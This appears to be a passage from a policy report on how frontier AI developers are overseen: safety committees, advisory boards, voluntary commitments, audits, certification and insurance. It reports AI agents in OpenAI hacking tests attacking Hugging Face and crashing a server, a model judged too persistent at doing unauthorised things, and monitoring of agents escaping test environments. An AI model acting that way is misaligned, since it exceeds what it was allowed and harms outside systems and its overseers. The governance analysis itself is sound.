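It helped that the OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. He has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government and founded the research centre where METR began. In his government work, he steps back from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He isn't a complete outsider, having led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, but he is willing to be blunt about the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

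### Releases the committee delayed or cleared

The evidence that the committee has delayed models comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the trial transcript. Kolter said that besides the two formal requests, the committee had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, which "wound up actually causing a delay". He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

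Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can affect a launch date, because it would have been risky to invent delays in court that other witnesses could deny. The details of his account are also plausible. The company needs the committee's approval to launch, so the committee can cause a delay just by asking a question that someone has to answer first. If the board were only advisory, the company could release the product before answering.

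OpenAI hasn't said, though, which models were delayed, for how long, what worried the committee or what changed as a result. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

OpenAI's best-known delays don't show whether the committee has changed a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, attributes Astra's summer delay to the company's own tests and framework and doesn't mention the committee. The company released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced. If the right of approval works as the memorandum describes, the committee presumably cleared that release and may have influenced its conditions, which included initially limiting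 the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to unease among the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger that it would do things nobody had authorised. Again, the committee may have been involved, but staff get the credit in the published explanation.

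It's also unclear from public information what, if anything, the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it included the events leading up to the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it wasn't required. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Someone with the authority to stop the work might have asked why it was resuming so soon. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

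Not For Private Gain gives a plausible explanation for how the committee could miss such things. The committee's five or so members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public sign that it has its own staff, although the company must provide the foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs. The directors can read a briefing before a launch, but they can't follow what thousands of agents are doing during training, so they would depend on managers to recognise a problem and report it.

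The groups also note that OpenAI hasn't published the contract behind the right of approval or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". A narrow definition might cover public launches but leave internal tests to management. The groups want OpenAI to publish the terms and disclose when the committee has used its powers. They are campaigners who opposed the restructuring, but this request is modest. Christiano, who joined the committee, thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far people outside OpenAI can verify little about the committee.

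In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, tried to take a complaint to the committee. Receiving complaints is another of the duties on Schuett and colleagues' list. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed the committee first among three bodies that they thought were responsible for overseeing safety. But they wrote after losing their jobs, and a contact point for whistleblowers does most good when employees trust it enough to use it earlier.

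### The well-being council and Adult Mode

OpenAI's other board has disagreed more publicly with the company. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of specialists in mental health, child development and how people use computers. They were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions.

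The council had some influence on small matters from the start. OpenAI consulted several of its members about parental controls for ChatGPT before the council formally existed. They helped choose which controls to build first, and their comments shaped the wording of the messages that tell parents when a teenager may be in distress. This work was useful, and OpenAI had no reason to resist it.

OpenAI planned an Adult Mode that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text for adults. The council's eight members unanimously warned against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access. One member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", mentioning people who had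 killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI kept developing the feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company later postponed the launch indefinitely, while insisting that Adult Mode was still coming. The council may have contributed to the postponement, but OpenAI had another strong reason. Its age-estimation software was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

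The council had predicted this kind of failure, so its advice was good. Yet OpenAI kept working on the feature after the experts it had picked unanimously opposed it, and the public learned of their opposition from a newspaper. If the council had been able to publish its advice, OpenAI would have had to answer it at the time.

### Boards that companies closed or went around

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council has the shortest record of all. Google announced it in March 2019 with eight members and a plan for four meetings a year, followed by a report summarising the discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial, employees petitioned against them, and council member Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he was leaving. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had advised on any product.

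Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, blame the council's failure on how Google chose its members and on the lack of a clear structure giving it authority. The first explanation is more convincing. If the same members had held binding powers, the row would probably have been even bigger, because more would have depended on who they were. The lack of authority may explain why Google gave up so easily, since embarrassment was the only consequence of closing the council.

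Axon's board lasted longer, and the company followed its advice on a product. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose at the time. Axon had not yet launched the product, so it gave up only possible future sales.

Three years later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted the same board on this plan, and a majority of members had advised against even a limited police trial of such drones. Nine of the 11 members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for frontier AI audits. Axon then paused the project.

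The resignations and the resulting bad publicity probably had more effect than the earlier vote, but members can resign only once. Axon's next advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, is less demanding because it gives feedback on a limited number of products.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with their joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review and approve models before either company put them into products. Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without first getting the board's approval. Piedmont Exedra reports that the board came up again at the Musk trial, where Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Campbell thought the model itself was not a huge risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying the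 company still needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

Campbell was right to care about the precedent. If a partner can skip a review because a model seems harmless, the partner is making the judgment that the board was set up to make. The case also shows the limits of formal authority, because a board can't refuse a release it hasn't heard about. Somebody needs to make the launch technically impossible without the board's approval, for example by withholding the credentials needed to serve a model to the public.

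At least one internal board has a better record. Schuett and colleagues credit DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which is made up of employees, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It helped the committee that DeepMind itself wanted to handle the release carefully.

### What Meta did about AI-made media

The Oversight Board has the most visible record on generative AI of these bodies, because it publishes its decisions and Meta responds. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make it look as if President Biden had touched his granddaughter inappropriately. The board agreed that Meta had followed its rules in leaving the video up, but called the rules incoherent. They covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had never said, so they allowed a crude edit that showed somebody doing something they had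 never done.

The board recommended widening the rules and labeling content more often instead of removing it. Two months later, Meta announced that it would label a broader range of AI-made video, audio and images, and would stop removing content solely because it broke the old rule on manipulated video. The board's influence is easy to trace here because the recommendation and the response are both public and came close together. But Meta was not obliged to follow the recommendation, and labels were cheaper and less controversial than deciding what to delete.

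Later that year the board considered two explicit AI-made images of famous women, one from India and one from the United States. Meta had removed the image of the American woman but left the other on Instagram even after a user reported it. The board's decision to take the case led Meta to remove the second image, and the board later ruled that leaving it up had been wrong.

The board did not decide in either case whether Meta should release an AI model. It reviews content already on a platform, and a single post is easy to remove or restore, so Meta gives up very little when it loses a case. Agreeing in advance to let outsiders postpone a flagship model would be a much bigger concession, and nothing in the board's record suggests that Meta would make it. Drukarch and Viktorova mention the criticism that the board's scope is too limited, and that criticism is fair for generative AI.

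### Research review as a model

Universities have much more experience of reviewing projects before they start. Their institutional review boards examine research on human subjects and can require changes before researchers recruit volunteers. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI company's board could do similar work, but consider dangers to society as well as to the people in a study.

Stanford University has tried something similar with its Ethics and Society Review, which asks researchers seeking certain AI grants to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, and researchers receive the money only after completing the process. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey of the researchers, 58% said the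 review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. People may exaggerate how much a review influenced them, especially when the university is asking, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a different experiment. There was no comparison group of similar projects without a review. Academics applying for a grant also have less to lose from a delay than a company racing its competitors.

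The timing of Stanford's review probably transfers to AI companies better than the numbers do. At the proposal stage, nobody has spent a year on the project or promised it to customers, so it is easy to change. By the time a finished model reaches OpenAI's committee, the company has paid for the training and may have a launch date. An AI company could copy Stanford by requiring approval before it allocates computing power to a large training run. Drukarch and Viktorova recommend something similar for AI projects in general, with reviews that start at the idea stage and affect budgets and timetables.

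Research boards also have the weakness that they judge a plan, which would matter more in AI because a frontier model may turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. The model would therefore still need a review before release, even if it had an early one.

### Could one board cover several companies?

Companies could make a review board harder to dismiss by sharing it, since no single company could then close it. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board could contract with more than one company and build up expertise over time. A shared board would also see how different developers handled the same problem. If the six signatories of the White House accord split a budget the size of the Oversight Board's, each would pay about $3.3 million a year.

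Supporters can cite the Oversight Board as proof that a large technology company will obey outsiders on some questions and keep funding them after they rule against it. The board has a charter, publishes its reasoning and has a budget that doesn't depend on its latest decision. These features could also be useful to an AI board, whatever questions it decides.

A company can easily ignore or abolish a board it created, as Google and Axon have shown. A contract helps, but the company can let it expire, or accept the penalty for breaking it if a launch is valuable enough. Sharing the board among developers doesn't fully solve this, because a developer that thinks it is falling behind can leave, which would give the others a reason to leave too. A shared board might also become cautious about upsetting any member company.

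Still, a voluntary design can make a board harder to abolish, although at most it can stop a company from doing so quickly, cheaply or in secret. OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before weakening its committee, which is a bigger obstacle than Google faced. Meta has already placed several years of funding for its Oversight Board beyond its immediate control.

### The features that go with influence

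These cases cover fewer than a dozen boards, which faced different kinds of decisions, so any pattern could be a coincidence. A company that gives a board real power may also be one that would have behaved well without it. Even so, the cases suggest that a board's most important feature is a place in the approval process that the company can't skip. OpenAI's committee could delay models because they needed its review, and Stanford's panel had influence because researchers couldn't get their funding without it. By contrast, Axon announced its drones without asking its board, and Microsoft reportedly ran its test in India without asking either.

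Independence alone seems to achieve less than the power to delay a release. The well-being council and Google's council were made up of outsiders but had no such power, while OpenAI's committee had it despite being full of insiders. Nobody knows whether a more independent board would have stopped something the committee approved, so this doesn't show that insiders are a better choice. It does suggest that a company should choose a modest group with a veto over more impressive advisers without one, and then make the group more independent.

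Publication comes next. It gave the Oversight Board some influence over policies it could not change, and public resignations hurt Axon after private advice had failed. The evidence that funding matters is weaker. Axon's board had staff support from outside the company and Axon still bypassed it, while OpenAI's committee, which had no known staff, delayed models. A budget probably matters more for finding problems than for acting on them, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to think that OpenAI's committee needs one.

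OpenAI could easily improve the evidence by naming the model involved in each of the two formal delays, saying how long the delay lasted, and describing what changed before the committee approved the release. The models are probably public by now, so most of the commercial reasons for secrecy should no longer apply.

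## How are voluntary promises supervised?

OpenAI's safety committee has some power over the company because a launch needs its approval. Most promises AI companies have made to governments and the public have no such supervisor. Journalists, researchers and campaigners compare the promises with what the companies choose to publish.

### What makes a promise checkable

A promise can be properly checked only if it specifies what the company will do, by what date or at what threshold, who will check, what the checker may see, and what happens if the company fails.

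A voluntary promise can be specific without naming anyone to check it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling future superintelligent systems, over four years. The promise included an amount and a deadline, but OpenAI named nobody to check it and didn't publish how it divided its computing power. Fortune reported the following year that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team. The public had to rely on anonymous sources for this information, which an auditor could have checked in a usage log.

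The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains a vaguer promise that is easy to improve. According to Mascellino, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its internal controls are working, including one to stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The right-hand column below is an invented version of this promise that covers all five points.

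| | The accord | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Assess whether the controls work | Try to get the company's agents out of their closed test environments and onto the internet |
| Threshold or date | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Finish by 30 June 2027; any escape that monitors don't report within 30 minutes is a failure |
| Checker | An "independent" auditor | A named firm that did not design the controls and does no other business with the company |
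| Access | Left to the company | Every test environment, the monitoring logs, and the engineers who run them |
| Consequence | None stated | The company stops using the affected environments until the auditor confirms a repair, and the auditor publishes the result |

The checkable version is also much narrower. A company could keep it and still have poor protection against biological misuse, so perhaps a dozen such promises would be needed to cover what the accord covers in a paragraph. This is one reason companies and governments like general wording. Their motive is not always cynical, since a rule about test environments may be out of date within a year, but a vague promise lets the company decide afterwards what it meant.

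### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 covered eight subjects, including testing before release, protection of model weights, labels for AI-made content and public reports on what models can do. The companies said they would keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force. Several of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best ones available at the time, and the companies didn't agree on how to measure a model's power. The White House appointed no one to check whether the companies kept the commitments, and the text set no penalty for breaking them.

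The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were better in one respect because they had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. Four more companies joined later.

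The deadline worked reasonably well. Around the time of the Paris summit, about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework, and anyone could see which ones hadn't. The Seoul text was much weaker on outside checks. Companies were to consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders were involved in their risk assessments, "if at all".

Loose wording like this leads to disputes that nobody can settle. After Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge to be open about its testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The parliamentarians' reading better fit the purpose of the pledge, since a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. But the pledge set no date for publication and did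 not specify whether an "experimental" release counted, and no body was responsible for ruling on the dispute.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter than either of these, at one page plus signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

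The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator reassesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

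This design is sensible on paper and close to the one that banks and other large companies use, but the signatories left important terms open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real because nothing in the accord, as Desai describes it, would stop a company from hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

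The accord has no enforcement either. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that President Trump compared the document to "a constitution", though constitutions are usually enforced by courts. The signatories and the administration seem to disagree about how much the accord achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

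#### The task force and its dates

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. CBS News reported that Trump announced it after meeting the companies' leaders. In mid-October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

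On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines for the accord's promises. This improved on the September text, which had none. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal monitoring team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, the day the standards are due, so a committee could easily meet without any audit results. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold the board meeting is also softer than the others. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external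 auditor*, companies only "will aim to" hold it.

On 1 January, reporters will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and who that auditor previously worked for. This supervision is modest, but it costs nothing and wasn't possible under the 2023 commitments. The task force could strengthen it by publishing the auditors' names, the scope of their work and any missed deadline on one page.

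Separately, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government framework for reviewing certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a return to the kind of safety review Trump abolished when he revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. If the accord's board committees received the results, directors would have at least one source of evidence that their own managers had not commissioned.

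### Outside review in the safety frameworks

A company's safety framework is more specific than anything it has signed with a government. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mention outside parties, but each leaves the company considerable discretion.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, makes the strongest commitment of the three. In certain circumstances, it requires outside experts to review the company's risk reports. These experts must have no major conflicts of interest and must see the reports with few or no redactions. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet meet the conditions for a mandatory review, but that it was running pilots anyway.

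OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework provides for outside tests of dangerous capabilities if the company decides that a launch warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to having outsiders attack its safeguards. OpenAI can therefore skip outside testing without breaking its framework if it judges that a launch doesn't need it, though its safety committee could still insist on testing.

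Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, is even less strict. It allows outside involvement but doesn't require it for a release. If a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unresolved material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the appropriate governments. Internal councils are the main reviewers of the company's plans.

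OpenAI and Anthropic now do more than these clauses commit them to, because both have evaluators working on site after their chief executives' pledges in September. Going beyond a policy is welcome, but a company can stop doing so without breaking the policy. OpenAI would give more assurance by writing its embedded assessments into the Preparedness Framework, with a minimum number of weeks and a list of the launches that require them.

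### Scoring companies from the outside

Researchers have tried to supervise voluntary promises by scoring companies on how well they keep them. The most careful study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. It turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies that had signed by then, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

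The most striking result was for protection of model weights. The average score was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, and almost certainly not that the company had no security around its models. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some signatories had few frontier weights to protect. The researchers reasonably concluded that companies which make public commitments should say how they are meeting them, in a form others can verify.

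The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and an optional company questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. The grades depend heavily on what the panel considers adequate, so the ranking is more informative than the letters, and it can embarrass the companies near the bottom.

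Other researchers have assessed the promises rather than the companies' behaviour. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, which supports the worry that an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework is using a weak standard.

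Asking the companies directly doesn't solve the problem. In 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, followed up with the signatories of a different promise, the accord technology companies made in Munich in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI in that year's elections. Companies could point to steps they had taken, such as labelling synthetic images. But the accord did not require them to report their progress, and nobody independent verified their claims, so the Brennan Center had trouble judging how much difference the accord had made.

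All of this scoring rewards disclosure. A company that publishes an excellent policy on internal monitoring and ignores it gets a higher mark than one that monitors every agent but publishes nothing. Scoring also tends to happen once or twice a year, and a company may have released several models in between. It can't detect that engineers switched off a safeguard for a weekend. But it is cheap, and it covers companies that would never let an auditor in. It may be most useful for deciding where auditors should look. For example, an auditor who starts work at one of the eleven companies could spend the first week on weight security.

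### When a company rewrites its promise

A supervisor can do little if the company can change the promise before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, partly because Anthropic publishes old versions and explains its changes, which not every company does.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter protections at each level. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause. This promise was checkable in most respects because it included a threshold and an action, but Anthropic largely judged for itself whether it had crossed a threshold.

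In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model it released under that level's protections. Anthropic described the change as clarifying which attackers the standard was meant to cover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was among those who objected. Even if stopping a skilled insider was never realistic at that level, the timing is hard to defend because Anthropic made the change just as the standard was about to apply.

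#### Dropping the pause

Version 3 made a much bigger change by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause on its own whenever its protections fell short. It divided the company's measures into those it would take regardless of what its competitors did and those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. According to TIME, it would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

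Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved poor at showing whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, so months could pass without anyone being able to tell whether a model was dangerous. Some of the protections required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. And if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

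The last reason is serious, and anyone who believes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals should give it some weight. It also makes some sense to remove a rule that gives staff a reason to conclude that a model is just below the threshold. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar escape clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

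Anthropic already knew about competition when it promised in 2023 to pause if necessary. The promise was valuable to outsiders only because it would apply when pausing put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation came closer. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Companies considering a similar promise have also learned that they can drop it later and face only a few days of bad press.

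Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise, so a company can act carefully without one. But without the promise, no one, including a supervisor, could have told Anthropic that it was obliged to delay.

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives some protection against a hasty rewrite. The protection would be stronger if the company gave 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a safeguard, published an outside reviewer's opinion of the change, and kept the old rule for any model already in training. These terms would still have allowed Anthropic to adopt version 3, but not to relax the insider standard eight days before a launch.

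### Certificates

Business customers often rely on certificates because they can't audit every supplier. Three kinds come up most often in AI.

| | What the assessor examines | Who issues it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI: policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, records | Independent certification bodies, usually accredited by a national authority | Yearly checks, with a full audit every three years |
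| SOC 2 | Controls over customers' data, especially security | Accounting firms, as a report and not strictly a certificate | Usually yearly |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it, including technical tests | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), using approved auditors | Technical tests every quarter |

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, but neither body issues certificates. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. An assessor reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and looks at samples to see whether the company follows its procedures.

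The standard requires a company to have criteria for acceptable risk, but the company writes them, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer could record the risk, assign it to a manager, discuss it at the proper meeting and accept it under its own criteria. The assessor could find every step in order even though the model is as dangerous as before. A certificate can also cover only part of a company, so a buyer needs to read the scope as well as the title.

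The certificate is still useful. A company that can't say who is responsible for a risk probably isn't managing it well, and good records help an auditor of the model's safety work faster. But a certified process isn't evidence about a particular model, and people can easily mistake it for that when the logo appears on the same web page as the product.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. Its assessors try to make an AI agent leak data, produce harmful output or take actions it shouldn't. Desai welcomes a recent joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, so that one engagement covers both an agent's behaviour and the controls around it. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on yearly ones, although an agent may get a new model or a new tool between tests. The standard is mainly meant for businesses that use agents for jobs like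 customer service. A bank could learn a fair amount from it about the chatbot it is buying, but very little about whether the developer's unreleased models could escape from a test.

### Insurance

AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, and an insurance policy can meet all five conditions for a checkable promise. The insurer can require a particular safeguard by the time the policy starts, inspect it, demand the records, and raise the premium or refuse a claim if the company has stopped maintaining the safeguard.

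A few insurance policies already work somewhat like this. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses a model, and the policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls well below its initial level. This gives the insurer a reason to measure performance carefully before issuing a policy.

Frontier developers are harder to insure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Cover of $300 million gives an insurer limited influence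 over a company that earns billions, and a developer that pays its own claims has no insurer to answer to. For now, insurers probably supervise the businesses that deploy AI better than they supervise the companies that build it.

### Internal audit

Outside supervisors depend on what the company records about itself, and internal audit checks those records. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* how this works in other large companies. The staff who build and run a product are the first to manage its risks. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors then examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they are checking.

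At an AI developer, the first group might run a monitor that watches agents for signs of hacking, while the second sets the rule that someone must review each alert within an hour. An internal auditor would check 50 alerts from the past month to see how many waited more than an hour. If nobody had reviewed 12 of them at all, the board would hear about it, even if the head of the monitoring team preferred to fix the problem quietly.

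An outside auditor with six weeks on site could repeat the internal auditors' check on ten of the same alerts. If the results matched, the auditor could rely on the rest and use the time saved to examine something nobody had looked at. Internal auditors also know which systems exist, so they can help fill gaps in the incomplete lists that make outside auditors easy to mislead. ISO/IEC 42001 requires certified companies to carry out internal audits, but these cover the management system and may not examine a model's behaviour at all.

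Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows people down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its staff's ability to recognise bad practices. This last problem may be the hardest to fix in AI because so few people can judge a monitoring system.

Reporting lines matter as much as skill. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI staff saw a problem, but their warning went no further than executives who could overrule them. An internal auditor who reported directly to the board might have raised it there.

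The internal team in the accord's second layer is a form of internal audit. Whether it works will depend on details the signatories haven't published, such as who can dismiss the team's head. The companies must form these teams by the same day they hire their outside auditors, so a company starting without one will have hardly any internal findings to hand over when the first outside audit begins.

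## What have studies of auditing in other fields found?

The evidence on AI audits consists of case histories, which rarely show what a company would have done without the audit. Older fields have many more audits to compare. In India, economists randomly changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked and then measured the pollution. Other researchers have compared thousands of factory audits, or retested software after a public audit criticised it. These studies all measured something simpler than the risk of a frontier model, so their findings about auditors' incentives apply to AI better than their methods for checking auditors' work do.

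### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times to measure air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to redesign these audits, and reported the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

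The old system already had several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

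The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
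- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but in the repeat readings only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low that it looked suspiciously clean.

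Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

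Plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audit visit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollution, but only water pollution clearly fell. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the overall estimate, which dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

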